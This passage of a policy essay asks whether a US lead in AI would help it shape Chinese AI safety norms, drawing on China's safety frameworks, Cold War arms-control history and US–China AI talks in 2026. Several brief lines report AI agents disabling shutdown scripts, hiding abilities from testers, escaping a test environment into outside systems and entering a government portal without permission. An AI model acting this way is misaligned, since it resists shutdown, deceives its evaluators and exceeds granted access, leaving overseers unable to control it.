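The second version, from September 2025, added a system for grading risks and a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the grading system could foreshadow technical standards and perhaps regulations. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the change a "major leap" and said the framework was meant to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival.

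TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued a third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in September 2026. The committee warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and asks whether its speed and direction will escape human control, but still makes innovation the first priority. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

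American influence is clearest in the committee's evidence. Citing industry reports, the committee describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The last example closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in 2026. If the committee had that incident in mind, an American accident helped persuade Chinese officials without any American official asking them to change a rule.

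Safety was already rising on Beijing's agenda before Mythos. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes this largely to the technology's development, but also to groups inside China that brought the issue to the leadership's attention. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel 2024) names some of the people involved, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance. Both had warned that reckless development could threaten humanity, and Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work.

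By July 2026, Xi was warning in public about losing control of AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* believes this was Xi's first such warning about AI specifically, but doubts that it yet reflects Western safety researchers' worry about misaligned models. All of this happened while the American lead was well short of 12 months, so China took an interest in safety without being far behind.

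China has also built an organisation in which to write norms. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. The organisation's aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's summary mentions no limits on what developers may build. By November there were 38 founding members, and that month China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

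In the same week, Xi promised 30 countries a Chinese AI system for weather warnings and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (Fortune, 2026). China can therefore attract other countries to its own norms by offering such benefits, even though it is behind in frontier AI.

### Why Beijing might refuse

Xi told the same conference that closer partnerships could help prevent "historical injustice in AI". He was appealing to developing countries, but the same fear applies to China. A country that is behind may suspect that rules written now would keep it behind permanently. The Soviet Union suspected this of the American Baruch Plan for atomic energy, and refused it. The suspicion is reasonable for some rules, such as an agreement that both countries halve the speed of their AI development. But a rule that every lab must test its models for weapons-related knowledge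 wouldn't hold China back much, so fear of staying behind is a poor reason to refuse it.

Chinese officials also treat American chip policy as a safety problem. Among the risks to AI supply chains, the Chinese standards committee's third framework lists countries that use technological monopolies and export controls to put up barriers to development and maliciously cut off supplies. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to preserve "technological hegemony". Anthropic, by contrast, hopes the controls will increase American influence over Chinese safety.

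China's objection to the chip export controls is partly self-interested, since it wants the chips. It also doesn't oppose export controls on principle, and by late October 2026 it had new AI export controls of its own, which Concordia AI covered in its briefing that month. Still, a Chinese official who sees the chip controls as containment is likely to see a safety rule from the government that imposed them as more containment.

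A rival also has reason to refuse because the leader has not bound itself. Gold observed in September that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. American diplomats would struggle to ask China for restraint that their own president rejects. Wen, the legal scholar, wants a more equal arrangement in which major countries build trust and borrow from each other's rules.

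In Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that talk of an "AI race" gives people incentives that conflict with safety and increases mistrust. She also warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. If she is right that race talk increases mistrust, an American government that describes its lead as winning a race makes its own norms harder for China to accept.

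Some Americans doubt that China would keep to strong rules, whoever wrote them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Yet some Chinese proposals are quite strict. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body close to the country's internet regulator. The report suggests joint restrictions on AI in fields related to weapons of mass destruction, and emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. No government has had to apply these proposals, so they are weak evidence against McGuire's view.

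### A test in military AI

The United States has tried to write norms that China could adopt. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, which isn't legally binding, governments should use military AI lawfully, test it properly, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 countries, mostly American allies and partners, endorsed it, but China didn't.

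Washington launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague. China did endorse the summit's own statement. The next two summits were in Seoul and A Coruña, Spain.

| Document | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | more than 50 | Yes | Yes |
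| US Political Declaration (2023) | more than 50 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | more than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | 45 | No | No |

China's different answers in The Hague suggest that it matters who writes a norm. But the summit's statement was also vaguer than the American declaration, so China may have objected to the declaration's content. Its refusal in Seoul, where the United States was not the host, fits an objection to content better. The Seoul text included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and two months later Xi agreed with President Biden on much the same thing. China seems to have found this norm easier to accept in an agreement between two equal parties.

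The 2026 summit went worse, with only 35 countries endorsing the outcome by the following week, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. The number later rose to 45, as listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The declaration was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Several delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). China's delegate, Li Chijiang, presented China's own concept of "human-centered" military AI at the meeting, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

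American models were ahead of Chinese ones throughout these three years, yet China didn't join the American declaration, and the United States didn't stay committed to the kind of norm it had promoted in 2023. Military AI is an imperfect test, though, because a lead in chatbots is not the same as a lead in weapons, and Washington offered China nothing for signing. The case therefore shows the limits of persuasion, but not what the United States could get by using its leverage.

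### Norms that travel with cheap models

The models people use may influence what they expect from AI, even though most users will never read a declaration. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* judged in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had caught up with or even passed their global counterparts in capability and adoption. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that these models carry Chinese technical standards to developing countries. If so, the follower can spread norms without catching up at the frontier.

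It's less clear which norms a downloaded model carries. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. But when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a developer in Mexico or Egypt would encounter little of it. Developers can also retrain an open-weight model to remove what they dislike.

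Open release may be the most influential norm. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that China appears to share its best models with everyone, while American companies keep even their older ones closed. A government that has built its services on free Chinese models has a practical reason to oppose rules against releasing them. An American norm that developers should keep control of their most capable models would therefore meet resistance from many governments besides China's, and the Chinese models would still be free if the American lead grew.

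Anthropic recognises part of this problem, treating global distribution as a separate front in the competition. It also notes that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. In May it wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open release, but two months later Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights, and the next day Xi urged the Shanghai conference to encourage open source (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

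Beijing may still set limits. The Jamestown Foundation expects that it could introduce "tiered governance", with controls that depend on how risky a model is. The third framework criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can't easily check them, but it also warns that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers can't repair every copy. American labs have similar worries about open release. If China restricts its most dangerous models, it will probably be because its own officials have come to share those worries, which is more likely as Chinese models become more capable.

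## What did earlier leaders in weapons technology do with their lead?

The fear that a leader's rules will keep the follower behind is much older than AI. During the Cold War, the United States led the Soviet Union in several weapons technologies, and historians can now read many of the secret papers from both sides. We compare four cases: the atomic bomb, missile defence, missiles with several warheads, and biological weapons. For each, we ask how far ahead the United States was, whether it offered restraint, whether Moscow accepted, and whether the result lasted.

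### The atomic monopoly

In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had already warned that other countries would catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attacks could bring security after that. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, much as they had forecast.

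Their ideas shaped a March 1946 report written for a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. It proposed giving an international authority a worldwide monopoly on most of the important atomic energy work (OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office). The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the report's main author, believed that control could not rest on secrecy, so he and his colleagues focused on uranium, because nobody could make a bomb without it, however much they knew (Los Alamos National Laboratory). Advanced chips play a similar role in many plans for controlling AI.

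Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added penalties, which no country could veto, for breaking the rules. Moscow found the order of the steps just as hard to accept. The United States would keep its monopoly while the new authority took shape, according to A&E Television Networks' *This Day In History*. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to let inspectors in and give up its chance of a bomb before the Americans gave up their own bombs. A recent essay on AI, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American promise to disarm later a "pinky promise".

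Moscow wanted a ban on atomic weapons first. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which presents documents from Stalin's files, describes how Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan in October as a way to preserve the American monopoly. One of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned that his side seemed to oppose any checking. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection, but within the system of the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ten of the 12 countries on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals in December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

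Fairer terms probably would not have worked. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, was certain 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up building one, and that Stalin didn't expect Truman to disarm either. Aschenbrenner expects a follower to accept the leader's offer because it has no better option, but Stalin had one, which was to wait the four years it took to build his own bomb.

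The American monopoly on the atomic bomb also gave the United States little bargaining power. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) observes that the United States tried to use the bomb as a substitute for a large army, but it was too destructive to influence events. Communist governments took over much of eastern Europe while the United States was the only country with the bomb. Wu also faults American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

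### Missile defence

In 1964 Moscow turned down another American offer, this time to freeze the number of missiles. The Soviet Union was behind, and a freeze would have made American superiority permanent, according to Kieninger (2016) in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. In 1967 the United States had 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 by mid-1968. Kieninger finds that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had caught up.

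By then the Americans had started to worry about a system for shooting down incoming missiles, which the Soviet Union had begun building around Moscow in 1966. A country that could stop most of its enemy's missiles might feel able to attack first, and the enemy would build more missiles to get through. President Johnson proposed talks on limiting both missiles and missile defenses.

President Lyndon Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, for arms talks when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Over lunch the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to a "bemused" Kosygin why missile defences were dangerous (National Security Archive, 2021). The official American account of the meeting, Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, records Kosygin's reply that offensive weapons had caused most of the trouble. McNamara said he wanted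 to limit those too. Kosygin then brought up the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East, and wouldn't set a date for talks. Kosygin may have had no authority to bargain, as his ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later said.

Johnson later approved a small American defence system, and in 1969 President Nixon replaced it with a modified version called Safeguard, planned for 12 sites. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, saw it as a bargaining chip to get limits on Soviet missiles, according to Burr's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001). The Senate nearly rejected Safeguard in August 1969, and the vice president had to break a tie. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to let each country defend only its capital. The Soviet delegation liked the idea, though Burr suspects the White House had expected a refusal.

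The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972, which allowed each of them two defended sites. On the same day they agreed to limit offensive missiles for five years, in the first agreement of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. In 1974 they cut the number of defended sites to one each.

Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that a lead brings leverage. Kosygin put off talks when the United States had no missile defence system, and his government accepted limits after the United States started building one. The Soviets had reason to fear what American technology might add to such a system. The Americans also gained a concession on the scope of the talks. Until April 1971 Dobrynin insisted on settling defences first, but he then agreed to discuss offensive missiles, which the Soviet Union was building rapidly, at the same time.

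But the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in missiles by 1970, and Kieninger thinks it had been waiting for this. Both changes happened in the same three years, so the record doesn't fully show how much each one mattered. The Soviet Union also seems to have been losing faith in its own defences. CIA analysts noted in August 1970 that it had scaled back its plans, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm the system.

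Safeguard, the American missile defence system, was a weaker bargaining chip than it looked. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing papers, the administration could not have got all of it through Congress. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, worried that senators would be even less willing to pay for it if they learned how little defence the Soviets would settle for.

 

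Safeguard, the American missile defence system, probably helped the United States get the limits on offensive missiles, but the Soviet Union seems to have wanted limits on defences anyway. The United States also gained from Safeguard only because it was ready to give most of it up, whereas Anthropic doesn't propose to trade away any of the American lead in AI.

The United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect in 2002, after the treaty had lasted 30 years. Burr, writing in November 2001, describes a Bush administration determined to test new defences that the treaty prohibited, while Russia still saw the treaty as a source of stability. By 2002 the United States was much stronger than Russia, and a follower has most reason to fear that the stronger side will withdraw.

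### Missiles with several warheads

Meanwhile, engineers had found a way to get past missile defences by putting several warheads on one missile and aiming each at a different target. This technology is known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The United States first tested it in August 1968 and the Soviet Union in the summer of 1973, an American lead of about five years.

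MIRVs make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses at least one missile for each one it destroys, and gains nothing. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can aim at all 1,000 enemy missiles with 334 of its own and keep 666 in reserve. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 warheads, or about three for every American land-based missile.

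The agency's director, Gerard Smith, wanted both countries to stop where they were. He had to hurry because a ban would be easy to check only before either side had a working weapon. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to new deployments. Nixon forbade Smith to put his proposal to the Soviets.

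In April 1970 the White House offered to ban MIRVs, but Kieninger uses White House papers to show that Nixon and Kissinger designed the offer to satisfy Congress and be rejected by Moscow. They asked for inspections on Soviet soil, which they knew the Soviets would refuse, although several groups of American experts thought satellites were enough to verify a ban. The proposal also covered testing and deployment but not production. This would have stopped the Soviet Union from developing MIRVs while the United States, which was about to finish its tests, went on making them. The Soviet counter-offer, which banned production and deployment but allowed testing, was just as self-serving. Dobrynin recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had.

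SALT I did not limit MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles (1,607 land-based launchers to America's 1,054, and 740 on submarines to America's 656), but the Americans counted on having more warheads, about 5,900 to 3,700. The American briefing papers described the appeal as "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own". Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

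The Soviet Union began deploying missiles with multiple, independently targeted warheads in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were bigger than the American ones and could lift more, so on land the technology was worth more to the Soviet Union than to the United States, which had developed it first. The Defense Department's official history judges that a couple of hundred of these Soviet missiles could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

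Kissinger tried to close the gap in 1973 by asking Moscow to accept a freeze that would have let only the United States put MIRVs on land-based missiles. He privately called the American position so cynical that it embarrassed him, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejected the proposal. In late 1974 the two sides provisionally agreed to a limit of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, which was far too high to remove the danger.

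On 3 December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". Michael Krepon, who quotes him in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), isn't entirely convinced, because Kissinger had sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 predicting the threat to American missiles. According to *Kissinger the Revisionist* (Los Angeles Times), the Senate had also warned Kissinger at the time, and he had ignored it. If so, the White House understood the danger and still preferred to keep its lead.

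Nixon and Kissinger argued that MIRVs were the cheapest way to keep up with the Soviet Union, which was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a serious ban, and its negotiators didn't raise the subject in the first round of talks. But the United States had a five-year lead, and its own arms control agency was asking it to stop. The case is strong evidence against the assumption that a leader with time to spare will show restraint.

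### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years while journalists watched. In April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons but set up no inspections.

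This restraint did little to weaken the United States militarily. American officials had concluded that biological weapons had little military use, and the country still had its nuclear weapons. It's hard to say how large a lead Nixon gave up, as the Soviet Union also had biological weapons, but American biology was well ahead. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for years in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

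The Soviet Union decided to expand its biological weapons programme between 1969 and 1971, at about the time Nixon ended the American one, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The expanded programme used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, and it kept growing after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It eventually included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

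Zilinskas traces the decision partly to the Soviet lag in biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the leadership, wanted money to catch up with the West. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would give full support to one weapon. He could argue that the Americans were bound to use genetic engineering for weapons, and the generals were used to copying whatever the Americans did.

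Many on the Soviet side also didn't believe that the United States had stopped. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the American programme continued. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had added to the disbelief in the late 1960s by feeding Moscow false hints of a secret programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

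The evidence on Soviet motives is thin, because Russia keeps the documents secret and most of the witnesses were scientists who took no part in top-level decisions. Still, it suggests that a follower in awe of the leader's technology may find it hard to believe that the leader has stopped, a problem the race models leave out. A larger lead could make this worse.

The United States doesn't seem to have lost much by giving up biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union cheated. Leitenberg and Zilinskas find that the Soviets never completed a system for delivering germs by long-range missile. A country that stopped developing AI while its rival secretly continued would probably lose far more.

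### Comparing the cases

| Case | American lead | American offer | Soviet answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Sole owner for four years | International control, with American bombs given up last | No | Arms race |
| Missile defence, 1967–72 | In technology, though Moscow built first | Limits on both sides | Delay, then yes | Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left |
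| MIRVs, 1970 | About five years | A ban designed to fail | A counter-offer that suited Moscow | No ban, and Moscow caught up |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | In biology; unclear in weapons | Stopped first, then signed a treaty | Signed and cheated | Treaty survives, but Moscow broke it for about 20 years |

The firmest refusal came in 1946, when the lead was largest, and the only agreement that both sides kept for long came in 1972, when they had nearly equal missile forces. This fits Goldstein and Salib's argument for a truce between equals better than it fits Anthropic's argument. But other things had also changed by 1972. Stalin had died, each country had become able to destroy the other, and satellites let each see what the other was building. Any of these changes could explain the treaty just as well as the smaller gap does.

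The lead in atomic bombs lasted four years and the lead in MIRVs lasted five, at least twice as long as the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for in AI. Neither lead made an agreement easier to reach. A year's lead may matter more in AI, though, because AI changes faster than missiles did.

The best time to ban MIRVs was before the tests ended, but that was also when the leader was most eager to finish them. AI may have a similar moment. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a large training run because it needs a great many chips and a lot of electricity, while a finished model fits on a few hard drives. An agreement about what to train would probably be easier to check than one about which models a country already has.

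Each side's ability to check on the other seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of the lead. Missile defences need big radars and launch sites that satellites can see. But a germ weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, and the Soviet programme hid behind an ostensibly civilian drug company, Biopreparat. AI looks more like biological weapons in this respect, because the same data centre can train a model for medicine or for hacking.

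The choice of case can support almost any conclusion about a lead. Someone could cite missile defence to show that a lead brings leverage, or MIRVs to show that leaders waste their chances. Sources also disagree about SALT. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, presents it as a sign that bitter rivals can cooperate and as a step towards later cuts, while Kieninger argues that SALT I spurred the arms race.

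The four cases are also not fully independent, because they all involve the same two countries, and missile defence and MIRVs were parts of one negotiation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would add an example of followers accepting limits, and the locks on nuclear weapons would add an example of a leader helping its closest rival. A fair test would need a list of every lead in weapons technology, drawn up before anyone looked at how each one ended.

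### How AI differs

Governments owned all these weapons, so Nixon could end a programme with an order. Private companies build American AI, and their customers and investors want better models. Private ownership also makes a promise to stop harder to believe. Soviet officials wrongly suspected that the United States had moved its germ weapons research into companies and universities. Beijing would have better grounds for doubting an American president who announced a pause in AI, because companies really do most of that work.

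AI also spreads faster. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the atomic bomb, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. A leader in AI therefore has less time to make an offer while still ahead. It may also have to make the offer before the public has seen the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that people took radical plans for atomic control seriously after the bomb had destroyed two cities, and that there may be no such warning with a later technology.

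The most hopeful difference between AI and earlier weapons is that AI could harm the country that builds it. Nixon had little reason to fear MIRVs until the Soviets had them too. A government that thinks its own AI might escape control has a reason to slow down regardless of what its rival does.

Germ weapons also put the country developing them at risk, but that didn't stop the Soviet programme. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the main Soviet germ weapons institute, unknowingly caught plague in an experiment and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. The Kremlin decided the institute endangered the capital and moved it to an island in a lake 350 kilometres away, where the work continued.

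## Have US–China talks gone better when the American lead was larger?

The United States and China have had six obvious chances to agree on something about AI: a meeting of officials in Geneva in May 2024 and five meetings between their presidents from November 2024 to November 2026. During that period the American lead shrank from roughly a year to roughly half a year and then changed little, so these meetings are a small test of whether a larger lead helps.

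### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later made Anthropic's case for chip controls to the Senate, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

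The American lead was probably near its widest when the delegations met in Geneva. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chinese models were only just matching it by the time of the meeting, which suggests a gap of 12 to 14 months. Of the six meetings, only Geneva took place with a lead in the range Anthropic hopes for, and China used the meeting partly to object to the controls meant to preserve that lead.

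In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words. They didn't say how either could check the other's command systems, or how far an officer could rely on advice from AI before deciding. The agreement required very little change from the United States, which had announced much the same policy for its own weapons in 2022. By then the American lead in AI had narrowed. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched it four months later, so the lead seems to have been about four to seven months.

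Official US–China talks on AI appear to have lapsed in 2025. Trump and Xi made a trade deal when they met in South Korea that autumn. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. The American lead in AI was then about seven months by Epoch AI's measure.

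Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking ability. CAISI estimated the American lead at about eight months. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the leaders discussed AI only lightly and that neither government mentioned technology in its summary of the meeting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers 200 Boeing aircraft, more than 400 beef plants and at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, but doesn't mention AI.

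*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, is more favourable. It credits the visit with helping the two countries approach AI issues more pragmatically. That could be right, since the two governments set up formal arrangements four months later, but nothing they published in May committed them to doing so.

### One agreement, two texts

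Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September 2026, led to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describe them in almost the same wording.

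| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Beijing left it out of the text it published the next day. The difference probably doesn't matter much while everyone remembers what Trump means. But researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, so an official who reads Washington's text literally in a few years could conclude that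 the incident channel doesn't cover ordinary accidents.

Neither text defines an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it's also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. Washington might reasonably decide that this didn't concern Beijing, or that Beijing should know in case the next agent got into a Chinese portal.

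### Refusals before and after

Three weeks of alarm preceded the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) traces much of it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Both governments at first dismissed the warnings. Trump called them a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to give the United States one.

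Their officials were more practical. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese negotiators and concentrated on setting up the channel, according to Berkowitz. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of the two countries' trade consultations. So the negotiators were already meeting to discuss tariffs and didn't have to create a new forum for AI first.

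On 24 September, Trump said he expected no new AI guardrails from the summit. He wanted to leave AI as it was and said, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But at their meeting that day, Xi took a somewhat different position, proposing that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and guard together against its misuse.

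The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Late that night, the White House released its fact sheet, which included the dialogue and the channel. Within another day, Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported a further refusal on 2 October.

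Trump may have been speaking mainly to American voters and investors. But his refusals are also compatible with his government's agreement if he objected only to limits on American companies and to sharing their work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took a similar position. He supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A channel for incidents is consistent with that position.

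The United States was also the more reluctant side. On Anthropic's argument, a large lead should make the follower willing to negotiate, but Xi was already asking for talks while the American president was declining most forms of cooperation. Xi was asking only for talks, though, and Beijing might have been much less keen on an agreement that limited its own labs.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

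Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

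On 17 November the talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By 5 December neither appears to have announced a session separate from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count it as the November exchange. They may also have met without announcing it, or missed the date. There is no public sign that they have exchanged testing methods.

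Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to a "major military operation". The difference matters because a ship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. A rule that a human must approve any military decision could prohibit systems that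 navies already use, while a rule about major operations would not.

China's account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but he doesn't mention military decisions. The Lima agreement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding may cover far more, but so far the evidence for it is an American official's description. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

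### Setting the agreements beside the gap

The table gives the best available estimate of the American lead at each meeting. The two figures for 2024 are rough because they come from the release dates of a few models.

| Meeting | American lead | Result on AI | What the governments left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | 12–14 months | An exchange of views | Whether to meet again |
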